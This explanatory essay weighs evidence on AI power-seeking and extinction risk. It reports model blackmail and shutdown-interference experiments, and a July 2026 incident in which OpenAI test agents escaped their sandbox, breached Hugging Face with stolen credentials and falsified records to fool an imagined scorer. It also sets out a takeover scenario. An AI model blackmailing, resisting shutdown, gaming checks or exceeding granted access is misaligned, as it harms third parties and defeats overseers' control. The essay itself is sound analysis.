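Researchers use the term "specification gaming" for AI systems exploiting badly specified goals. One collection that Hadshar drew on had more than 70 examples. Most, like Carlsmith's boat race, came from games and simulations, but a few came from systems in use. In 2019 a healthcare system was supposed to identify the sickest patients, but its developers had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost. Black patients had worse access to care, so less money was spent on them, and the system rated them as healthier than White patients even when they had more chronic illnesses. This misalignment was harmful, but the system didn't seek power or make plans.

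The evidence of power-seeking was much weaker. Simple agents had shown it in toy environments, and some language models had written that they wanted to gain resources or avoid shutdown. Hadshar gave those statements little weight, because the models' training text contains many similar sentences. She suggested that the systems of 2023 might not yet be capable or goal-directed enough to seek power. That could be an excuse for missing evidence, but it also implied that examples would appear as systems got better at pursuing goals through long tasks.

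### Blackmail and shutdown

Anthropic published the best-known experiment, *Agentic Misalignment*, in June 2025. Its researchers gave 16 leading models from several companies jobs in fictional firms, where they could read and send emails without approval. In one scenario, the firm told the model to promote American industry. The model then read that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it that afternoon with a system that had a different goal. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

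The researchers varied the story to see what caused the blackmail. For some models, either the planned replacement or the conflict of goals was enough, and when the researchers removed both, the blackmail almost disappeared. In a more extreme version, the executive was stuck in a server room with too little oxygen, and the model could cancel the alert that would bring help. Most models cancelled it at least sometimes. This somewhat supports Carlsmith's point that a system might kill a person who threatened its plans, but it isn't evidence about what a system would do to people who posed no threat.

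Anthropic acknowledged that its stories were contrived, since they put the affair and the replacement side by side and left the model few other options. The company said it had seen no such behaviour in real use. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation seemed real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. These figures can't establish the alarming possibility that models behave well only when they suspect a test, because the researchers didn't choose which runs fell into which group, and the runs may have differed in other ways.

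Palisade Research, a nonprofit, ran a simpler experiment in 2025. The researchers gave models a few easy mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down if they asked for the next one. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers told o3 to allow the shutdown, it interfered in 7 of 100. They later tested 13 models in more than 100,000 runs. In the worst case, a model interfered 97% of the time despite being explicitly told not to.

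Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown mattered more. When they told the models they tested that the shutdown took priority, even if it left problems unfinished, the interference stopped completely. This is good evidence that those models had no strong drive to survive, but Carlsmith's argument doesn't require such a drive. A model that disables a shutdown only to finish its problems is behaving like Stuart Russell's coffee-fetching robot. It is encouraging, though, that a clearer instruction was enough to prevent this.

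### Lessons from a chimpanzee

In July 2025 Christopher Summerfield of the UK's AI Security Institute and several colleagues published *Lessons from a Chimp*, a critique of research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. The paper compares this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. When a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan, she signed "water" and "bird". Her trainers thought she might have invented a name for it, but she might have been pointing out the water and the bird separately. Another team had high hopes for a chimpanzee called Nim until they studied the videotapes and saw that he was often copying signs his teachers had just made.

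Summerfield's group saw the same weaknesses in the work on AI, which relied too much on striking anecdotes. Many studies lacked a clear hypothesis or a control condition to show what a model would have done without the supposed motive. Researchers hadn't agreed on what would count as scheming, and they used words such as "pretend" and "want" that imply a human-like mind. In one famous anecdote, GPT-4 told a worker on an odd-jobs website that it had poor eyesight, so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. A researcher had suggested some of the steps, but newspapers reported the episode as a machine deciding to deceive a human.

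These criticisms don't apply equally to every study. Anthropic varied the motives in its blackmail stories, and Palisade and the DeepMind researchers disagreed about a control condition, which settled at least part of their dispute. In September 2025 OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research came closer to what Summerfield wanted. They defined one kind of behaviour, covert actions such as withholding or distorting relevant information, and measured it in more than 180 test environments before and after extra training. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in a smaller model. They warned that some of the drop might be because the trained models were better at recognising tests.

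The critique is most convincing about how often systems would misbehave outside the laboratory. We can't infer the rate of blackmail in ordinary offices from a 96% rate in a story written to tempt a model. A case that nobody had scripted would help us estimate it.

### What happened in July 2026

On 7 July 2026, OpenAI began testing how well two of its models could attack software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public. The other was a research model that the company had trained to be unusually persistent and didn't intend to release. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. Each agent got a program with a known flaw and had to use the flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The company turned off the filters that would normally block such work and ran each agent in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate it from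 the internet and the other agents.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, no model has solved 198 of them. On 8 July, agents stuck on such tasks began leaving notes for each other through a shared internal service, and some of the agents got internet access.

OpenAI later invited two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board by 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work and handed over notes when their runs were about to end. One agent assigned jobs to hundreds of others. By 13 July the agents were signing some messages cryptographically, after one agent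 accidentally impersonated another.

About 700 of these agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They used stolen login details and flaws they had discovered to run their own commands inside the company's live systems, copy four private code repositories and some private data, and gain administrator-level access to some of its computing infrastructure. They gained that access less than 13 hours after their first command.

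The attack ended partly by chance. At about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all the main coordinators. METR doesn't know why but suspects that some outside process stopped them. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. Some of those agents detected that their stolen credentials no longer worked, sent messages to the others about it and waited.

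When Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked, OpenAI still didn't know that its own agents were responsible. Three days later, an alert about unusual activity in its systems led OpenAI to investigate. That day, agents running on a different unreleased model had found material left behind by the earlier ones and used it to regain administrator access inside OpenAI. On 20 July OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, stopped the tests and told Hugging Face. It ended all training and use of the research model on 25 July.

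There had been earlier signs. Agents in training had left each other notes in May, and a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test, which they decided they didn't need to stop. A week later the agents' activity overloaded the shared service, and OpenAI paused some of its tests, made repairs and started again on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) raises the question of whether companies' safeguards can keep up with such models. In this case people had seen a warning and misjudged it, so better software alone wouldn't have been enough.

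### What drove the agents

Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious. OpenAI says its agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, but METR's researchers came to a stranger conclusion.

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the hidden data for any task. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym, which led them to believe that an automated scorer would read the records of their work and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI hadn't set up such a check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks. Instead they spent days looking for ways to fool the imagined scorer, and METR thinks that most of them attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked.

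METR had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of other attempts, and 66 in gaining shared infrastructure or login details more generally. Learning about the scorer was the main motive for around 60. METR's researchers didn't have time to check these classifications carefully. Interest in the scorer is also hard to separate from interest in other attempts, since records of those attempts might have shown how the scorer behaved.

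The agents often recorded that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents objected. One refused to join what it called malicious activity, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to private data. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them alerted anyone.

OpenAI traces much of this to training. In one task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the website had no way to set one. The agent gained control of parts of its computer that it wasn't supposed to touch, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that such behaviour became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. This is the problem of badly chosen rewards that Carlsmith described, but in a system capable of serious damage. Persistence,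 which OpenAI wanted because it helps with hard tasks, made the problem worse.

Some of Summerfield's criticisms apply here too. METR writes about agents' "excitement" and "altruism", words that may make the agents seem more human than the evidence supports. The transcripts were so long that METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of them. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The investigators had only six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove confidential details from their report, although METR says nothing important was removed without acknowledgement.

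But the break-in happened regardless of how anyone describes the agents' motives, and the tasks that some model had solved serve as something like a control. The 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. This supports the view that the agents looked for other methods mainly because the intended one had failed, rather than because they had wanted access to other computers from the start.

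### Whether this was power-seeking

The example Hadshar could not find has probably now occurred, under Carlsmith's definition, which covers unintended power-seeking caused by faulty objectives. The OpenAI agents gained internet access, administrator rights and other people's login details on real systems, though nobody had told them to. Many of them valued these as potentially useful later.

The agents' behaviour still fell far short of the power-seeking in Carlsmith's argument. They appear to have sought access in order to pass a test, and there is no good evidence that they sought it for anything else. They made few attempts to hide from people, although they worked hard to deceive the scorer they imagined. One of them could have rebooted or deleted Hugging Face's servers but decided against it.

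They also showed little interest in surviving. Several agents agreed to risky experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, or end their runs, because the results might help others. One coordinator authorised such an experiment only if the volunteer accepted "permadeath", and the volunteer went ahead. This counts against the expectation that each AI system will protect itself above all. It isn't necessarily reassuring, though, because a group whose members will sacrifice themselves for a shared aim can be harder to stop than a selfish group.

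How far the agents would have gone is unknown. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full inquiry into such an incident should establish whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, but its agreement with OpenAI excluded that question. OpenAI did repeat ExploitGym with the instructions and software it uses in its products, and found that these could reduce the models' tendency to break into other systems more than a hundredfold. Customers are therefore much safer than the July events suggest, but the most capable models spend months inside the company before any customer uses them, often without those protections.

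It is also hard to say how typical the behaviour was. At most a small share of the tens of thousands of agents used the message board. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for several hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon took part. It seems that a model can behave acceptably almost every time it works alone and still behave very badly once it meets many copies of itself. The experiments of 2025 could not have shown this because they tested models one at a time.

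### Loss of control

80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* describes the break-in as the first known case in which a company lost control of its AI so badly that the same acts by a human would have been a serious felony. "Lost control" is reasonable here in its ordinary sense, but in discussions of AI risk it usually means that people can't readily regain control, and in this case they did. Hugging Face locked the agents out within three days of the start of the attack, and OpenAI was able to turn off the model once the company understood what had happened.

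The International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts wrote under Yoshua Bengio's leadership, had judged in February 2026 that current systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control. It added that experts disagreed widely about whether later systems would cause one, and warned that models were becoming better at telling tests from real use, which makes dangerous behaviour harder to find in advance. Five months later, the OpenAI agents showed some of the missing abilities:

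| Ability | What the agents did |
| --- | --- |
| Long-term planning | Ran joint projects for several days and passed work from one agent to the next |
| Hiding their actions | Falsified parts of their own records in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently only as small tests |
| Evading oversight | Operated for 12 days before OpenAI connected them to the attack, though they rarely tried to hide from people |
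| Gaining access to real-world systems | Took over parts of Hugging Face's computing systems, but no machinery or laboratories |
| Resisting shutdown | Apparently made no attempt to stop people shutting them down, and some gave up their own runs |

The first and fourth rows show progress most clearly. The third partly reflects OpenAI's mistakes, and agents that tried to avoid human attention might have done better or worse. The last row matters most for loss of control, but the July evidence is weakest there.

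In a more dangerous version of these events, agents that tried to deceive people as persistently as these tried to deceive a scorer might keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. They could then recruit the company's newer models, much as the agents of 19 July picked up what earlier ones had left behind, and interfere with the systems meant to detect them. If the company had meanwhile handed most of its work to AI, people might find it very difficult to regain control. Each of these steps extends something that happened in July, but nobody has observed the whole sequence, and the first step requires agents to have an aim that lasts beyond a single test.

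Even that sequence would end with AI systems controlling a company, or perhaps a government, and everyone still alive. The July agents had no robots to maintain their computers, no chemical plants and no apparent wish to hurt anyone, so they lacked most of what RAND's researchers thought an AI would need to cause extinction. In Carlsmith's argument, the break-in mainly supports the premise that alignment is difficult. It is also relevant to his hope that smaller accidents would give people time to respond. People did respond, but OpenAI had already had a chance to prevent the July accident after the ones in May and June.

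AI companies publish their own ratings of how dangerous their models are. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards, but that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The weapons rating is more relevant to extinction, because a cyberattack would need some further means of killing people.

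Both ratings describe what a model could do, not how likely it is to do it unasked. In October 2025, Anthropic tried to judge the second question for Claude Opus 4, and called the risk of the model acting on its own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe very low but not quite negligible. That model was much less capable than the ones companies were testing by the summer of 2026. The judgement also relied partly on Anthropic's ability to notice misbehaviour, and in July OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face until nine days after the attack began.

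## The dispute of September 2026 over whether the claim can be tested

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a mathematician, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. He wrote that the people developing AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is over. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied publicly that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within the next ten years at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

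Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views within days, according to Axios (*AI's extinction debate breaks containment*). Researchers had given similar warnings for years, but Fortune (2026) called this the first AI warning to go truly mainstream.

Both men made narrower claims than many headlines suggested. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that Hubinger did not consider current models an extinction threat and Coxon told CNN "Right now there's no risk of extinction". They feared a later system that would improve itself faster than people could supervise it. Coxon's post gave a deadline but no probability. Hubinger's probability was for a later deadline, 2036. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) merged the two claims into a chance of more than 10% by 2030.

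Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", but would not give a probability. He objected, in International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*, that a fixed percentage makes the outcome sound like a roll of the dice, when it depends on what companies and governments do. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board the day after Coxon's post, expected people to permanently lose control of a superintelligence unless alignment improved first. He wrote that "most people could die" if they lost control, an outcome that would be a global catastrophe but not extinction.

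The warnings became more urgent in November. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, expects an intelligence explosion in 2027. Christiano saw "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Such short timelines were unusual even among people who fear an AI takeover. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns*, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote late that month that superintelligence was arriving and that people might lose control of it. No Meta leader had signed the 2023 statement.

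### Demands for evidence

Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute scientist who doubts that AI could reach nuclear controls, told Scripps News that a scientific claim must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would show it to be false. Without this requirement, she said, science would resemble religious argument. Eric Xing called appeals to an unfathomable superintelligence "handwaving" and said this was fine in a debate but not in legislation. Michael Vermeer, who led RAND's extinction study, told the Los Angeles Times (*No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own*, 2026) that people present predictions of extinction as quantitative forecasts. He called them "prophecies" because each one depends on untestable assumptions about how extinction would happen.

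Nate Soares thinks the details of how an AI might cause human extinction matter little, because he expects a superintelligence to invent its own methods. In Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*, Stuart Russell suggested that a future AI might use engineered disease or nuclear war, or remove oxygen from the atmosphere. But he also said that chimpanzees, if asked how humans could wipe them out, probably couldn't give all the right answers.

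Russell's comparison explains why a missing pathway doesn't prove safety, but it doesn't show that a pathway exists. A beginner can predict that a chess champion will beat him without knowing the champion's moves, because stronger players have beaten weaker ones in thousands of games. Nobody has a similar record of contests between humanity and a superintelligence. The nearest substitutes are smaller contests that people can run, such as having AI systems try to get past particular defences.

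Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* puts the burden of proof on AI developers. It objects that almost any sacrifice seems tolerable when weighed against extinction, even though the severity of an outcome is little indication of its probability. It takes as its model the physicists who, before testing an atomic bomb, calculated whether it would ignite the atmosphere.

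How much evidence is "extraordinary" depends on where you start. The usual rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose someone starts by giving extinction from AI within ten years a probability of 1 in 1,000, or odds of 1 to 999. To reach Hubinger's 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, she needs evidence with a ratio of 111. Someone who starts at 5% needs a ratio of only about 2. The two could agree completely about the Hugging Face break-in and still disagree about whether Hubinger's figure was reasonable.

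So the slogan about extraordinary claims doesn't settle the argument, because it leaves open which starting point is right. A better reason to put the burden of proof on developers is that outsiders can't inspect the most capable models or the companies' internal experiments, so the people who have the evidence should produce it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor add a political argument in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and it can't give one if the forecaster who persuaded it gave no reasons.

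### Great harm without extinction

In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, accepts more of the argument than most critics do. He doesn't think machines are trying to take over, but he presumes that they will eventually be superintelligent. Even if they were already superintelligent, wanted to take over and couldn't be unplugged, he argues, someone would still have to explain how this would lead to the death of every human being. He says he has never seen anyone who fears extinction explain this with any sophistication. He thinks they underestimate people and know nothing about how wars work.

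Marcus is still worried about AI. In October 2026, he predicted that it would cost lives and said that letting companies police themselves was not enough (Moriarty 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*). He took much the same position in 2023. Briefly's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* quotes him describing how people might use AI to cause chaos in financial markets, the United States might wrongly blame Russia, and the dispute might escalate to nuclear war. He then said, "Extinction? I don't know."

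Marcus's objection is strong against any scenario in which machines attack and people fight back, since some people would probably survive, as RAND's researchers also concluded. It is weaker against Soares's scenario, in which AI runs industry, there may be no war to win, and, as he put it on the podcast Clearer Thinking, "we tend to die as a side effect". Marcus could reply that people would notice and resist long before that. Evidence can partly settle whether they would, and OpenAI's misjudgment of warnings in May and June 2026 gives some reason to doubt it.

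### Who gains from the warnings

Other critics thought the warnings were good for business. Hubinger's post came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and Axios reported that many people read it as either a public-relations blunder or fear marketing. At the end of September, journalists obtained a leaked prospectus in which Anthropic warned investors that its work could pose "existential risks to humanity". The Los Angeles Times columnist suggested that the warning might be "doom-bragging", or a distraction from the company's operating loss of more than $8 billion in the previous year. He also gave a more ordinary explanation, that leaving the warning out would have raised questions because Amodei had already talked about the danger in public.

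The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the AI industry has been allowed to set the terms of the debate and has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations no one else can understand. Paris Marx, in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, also doubts that the industry's account can be trusted. Ball's history doesn't entirely fit his thesis, since he mentions warnings from Stephen Hawking and Nick Bostrom, neither of whom ran an AI company. He is more convincing when he complains that journalists hardly asked where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from.

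Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* calls the probability of extinction unquantifiable but rejects the theory that the warnings are marketing. Politicians responded to the warnings by calling for hearings and pauses, which could slow the growth that AI companies need to justify their valuations. The article says that, as marketing, the warnings would be "a massive failure". An MIT Technology Review analysis, which Business Today summarises, also questions whether telling people your product might cause a catastrophe is an obvious way to sell it.

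Coxon does not appear to have had a financial motive for promoting Anthropic. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he left with no shares because he had worked there for four months and employees' shares vested only after six. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* reports that he still held OpenAI stock, but the temporary ban on improving models that he suggested would be unlikely to raise its price. Big Technology points out that whistleblowers can also gain from book deals, podcasts and jobs with campaign groups.

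A speaker's motive can make their testimony worthless as evidence, but it doesn't show that the testimony is false. If a company would issue the same warning whether or not it was true, the likelihood ratio of the warning is 1, and hearing it should neither raise nor lower your estimate of the risk. The same applies to people with a motive to dismiss the risk. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who have written some of the sharpest criticism of the extinction argument, run an AI company called Mechanize and say that their critics accuse them of destroying the world. They would plainly benefit if people stopped worrying, but this doesn't refute anything they have written.

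### What survival would and wouldn't disprove

"AI will kill everyone by the end of 2030" is a falsifiable claim, because anyone alive on 1 January 2031 could refute it. Nobody would be left to confirm it, but Khlaaf's test requires only that a false claim can be shown to be false. One such claim has already failed. In the Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, Shariatmadari (2025) recalls that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, once said that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Shariatmadari acknowledges that a serial doom-monger can still turn out to be right.

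Hubinger's claim is much harder to catch. If he is right that the risk is 10%, humanity will probably still be here in 2036. Suppose you are evenly torn between his figure and the view that the risk is practically zero. Ten years of survival has a probability of 0.9 on his view and about 1 on the other, so afterwards your confidence in his view should be

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.47

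In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) notes that forecasters normally make a prediction precise, set a deadline and wait, and that this is "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is the death of all humans. Waiting a decade would move you from 50% to 47%.

Some sceptics have made their own view even harder to test. In November the technology commentator Prakash Narayanan told Liron Shapira, in *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, that the probability of doom by 2050 was "literally zero". He expected AI to begin improving itself within a year, and incidents far crazier than the Hugging Face break-in, but none of them would change his mind. Under the odds rule, no evidence could change his estimate, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. He argued that somebody has to pay for every data centre, so competition will stop any one AI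 from taking control of the future. That argument is easier to test than his forecast, because people can watch whether competing AI systems restrain each other. In July about 700 agents cooperated instead, but they were copies from one company and weren't competing for customers.

### The book and its critics

Yudkowsky and Soares made the fullest popular case that superintelligence would cause human extinction in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. Its thesis, quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, is that everyone will die if any group builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques". The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* identifies three explicit premises in the book: a superintelligence could destroy humanity if it wanted to, it would almost certainly want something that destroys us as a side effect, and every existing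 plan to prevent this is doomed.

The second premise depends on an analogy with evolution, similar to Carlsmith's, in which people's love of ice cream is the unforeseen outcome. The book concludes that developers can't predict what aims a trained AI will pursue once it has more power. It predicts that the result will be fatal because most possible aims leave no room for people.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that this theory makes no testable prediction about any system short of superintelligence. The book's central chapter on misalignment has a fictional dialogue between two aliens and a series of stories about an imaginary AI company, but almost no experiments. An online appendix lists real misbehaviour, including blackmail in Anthropic's tests, cheating on programming tasks and an episode in which the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler".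 The book interprets these cases as signs of alien drives, while Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are all typically human.

That answer isn't very reassuring because, as a reader commented on the essay, one superintelligent human with selfish preferences would also be dangerous, so the aims needn't be alien. The essay makes a better point about how the book treats good behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI's friendliness is little evidence about its aims, because its developers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that you could say the same about a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. He might be generous or he might mean to poison everyone, but nobody would take the second possibility seriously without particular evidence of a plot.

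We know much less about the aims of trained machines, though, than about colleagues, who we know rarely poison each other. The book's real fault is that it treats bad behaviour as strong evidence and good behaviour as almost none. This is partly justified, because one failure shows that training can fail, while many successes can't show that it always works. But a theory that predicts frequent hidden bad aims should lose some credibility each time researchers look hard for them, in situations where a system has no reason to pretend, and find none.

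Carlsmith worried that people might not get a second chance to correct a powerful AI, and the book says they won't. Barnett and colleagues doubt that the line between a correctable AI and an unstoppable one is so sharp. They say Microsoft is hard to switch off but can't take over the world, and that AI systems will spend time in a similar middle range, where people can find and fix problems. They cite OpenAI's models, which became much more obedient from GPT-1 to GPT-5. They wrote this in November 2025, before OpenAI missed its chances to prevent the Hugging Face break-in.

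A commenter on the essay defended the book by arguing that some dangerous behaviour might appear only in very capable systems. This is possible, but anyone who relies on this argument gives up most of the chance to test the theory early, and also can't treat each new incident in a weaker system as strong confirmation.

Definitions can also protect the thesis from refutation. The book defines intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that this merges understanding with acting, so that any sufficiently intelligent system must by definition be an agent that shapes the world. If someone built a machine that surpassed every scientist but steered nothing, and everyone lived, a defender of the thesis could say that the machine was never a superintelligence. To rule out that reply, defenders would need to state beforehand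 which abilities count as superintelligence.

### Intermediate claims that could fail

The extinction argument contains several claims about things that people would survive to observe. Lawfare identifies three questions that the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system. Researchers can turn parts of these into tests:

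| Intermediate claim | Result that would count against it |
| --- | --- |
| Training gives AI systems unintended aims, and making them more capable doesn't cure this | Each new generation breaks rules less often, even in tests that it can't tell from real use |
| AI systems will block a shutdown or a change of goals when that helps with their task | Capable agents that could do so unnoticed almost never do, on many kinds of task and without special instructions |
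| AI that does AI research will speed up progress beyond people's ability to respond | AI does most of the research, but measured progress barely accelerates |
| An AI could get the physical work of an attack done without people noticing | In supervised trials with harmless substitutes, it can't get laboratories or suppliers to finish the job, or staff notice in time |

The evidence so far supports the first claim fairly well. The July break-in supports it, while OpenAI's success in training models to take fewer covert actions counts somewhat against it, though the models may have recognised the tests. The second claim has less support, because a clear instruction stopped the shutdown interference in Google DeepMind's experiment and the July agents apparently did not try to resist being switched off. The fourth has hardly been tested in this way.

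On the third, METR published new evidence on 5 November. After 11 weeks at Anthropic, four of its researchers concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. They measured the pace by scores on well-specified tests. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much". A doubling is well short of an explosion, but it is the kind of result to expect if the claim is true, and a sceptic might not have expected it.

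Harford describes another source of evidence, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. It asks AI forecasters how likely AI is to cause losses of various sizes, starting at a billion pounds or a thousand lives. Observers can score forecasts of these smaller losses against what happens. For the largest category, the death of a tenth of humanity, the forecasters give a probability of less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. Good scores on the smaller losses would be a weak reason to trust those figures, because a thousand deaths from a faulty medical system have little in common with a takeover by a superintelligence.

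None of the four tests covers the final step, the claim that an AI in full control would kill everyone or let everyone die. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* notes that even AI safety advocates who expect a superintelligence to seek world domination disagree about whether extinction would follow. Researchers could test a small part of the claim by putting agents in simulations where harming bystanders who pose no threat would slightly help with a task. If the agents consistently spared them, even when they believed nobody was watching, that would be modest evidence against the side-effect argument, though it wouldn't show what a far more capable system would do after taking control.

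### Why insiders' agreement is weak evidence

Marcus thinks Coxon is a useful witness to what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe, but sees less reason to trust those people about how the rest of the world works. In *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, Josh Marshall of Talking Points Memo asks where the probabilities come from, since most of the insiders know little about the fields in which they imagine extinction beginning. Herbert Lin of Stanford told Scripps News that "precious few" AI people know anything about nuclear weapons. Expertise in training models is relevant to the first and third claims in the table, but much less relevant to the fourth.

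Nor are the insiders' judgements independent. Anthropic attracts people who already worry about superintelligence, and they read the same books and talk to each other all day. The wider community is small too. Mother Jones notes that Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra of METR, another prominent voice in the November warnings. If *n* people's estimates are equally uncertain and the errors of any two have correlation *ρ*, averaging them is only as good as averaging

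*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred insiders are worth about two independent people. Nobody has measured the true correlation, but even at 0.1 the hundred would be worth only about nine.

Agreement among insiders can be very good evidence in other fields. When aircraft engineers agree that a wing will hold, they can point to load tests that engineers at a rival company could repeat. No such test supports Hubinger's 10% estimate. The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses, not facts, and in her book she takes the wide spread of AI forecasts as a sign that "we are clueless". Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* recommends examining the pathways and assumptions behind such numbers instead of arguing about the numbers.

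The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) attempted this in October in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*. He had long worried more about climate change, and his main argument against AI extinction had been that a machine would need wants before it could want to kill anyone. He came to see this as a first-layer argument, one with well-known replies that have in turn been answered. He thought the Yudkowsky and Soares book was better than he had expected, but remained too uncertain to recommend any particular view. He gave no percentage, but readers can check each of his reasons and say where they disagree.

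Insiders may also have seen something that outsiders haven't, which would be a good reason to give their views more weight. METR's November report could have helped settle whether they had, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. McCandlish said this evidence was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their research. One sceptic wrote that the report "is missing too much". Cotra, whose organisation had produced it, agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better concrete evidence.

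## Whether an uncertain risk can be a global priority

Governments pay for armies without being able to calculate the chance of an invasion, so the lack of a firm probability for extinction from AI doesn't settle what to do about it. The usual way to weigh an uncertain danger is to work out the expected loss, which is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. If there is one chance in a thousand that AI will kill all eight billion people, the expected loss is

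8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 8,000,000 deaths

Eight million deaths is more than half of the World Health Organization's estimate of excess deaths in the first two years of Covid-19. The eight million is an average. In 999 cases out of 1,000, AI kills nobody in this way, and in the remaining case it kills everyone. Governments can use the average to compare an unlikely disaster with likelier, smaller ones.

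The weakness of multiplying the probability of extinction by the number of deaths is that the result is only as reliable as the probability, which nobody can measure. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle 90% of nonzero estimates ran from about 1 in a million to 37%. The expected loss is 8,000 deaths at the bottom of that range, about as many as occur on the world's roads in two or three days, and three billion at the top.

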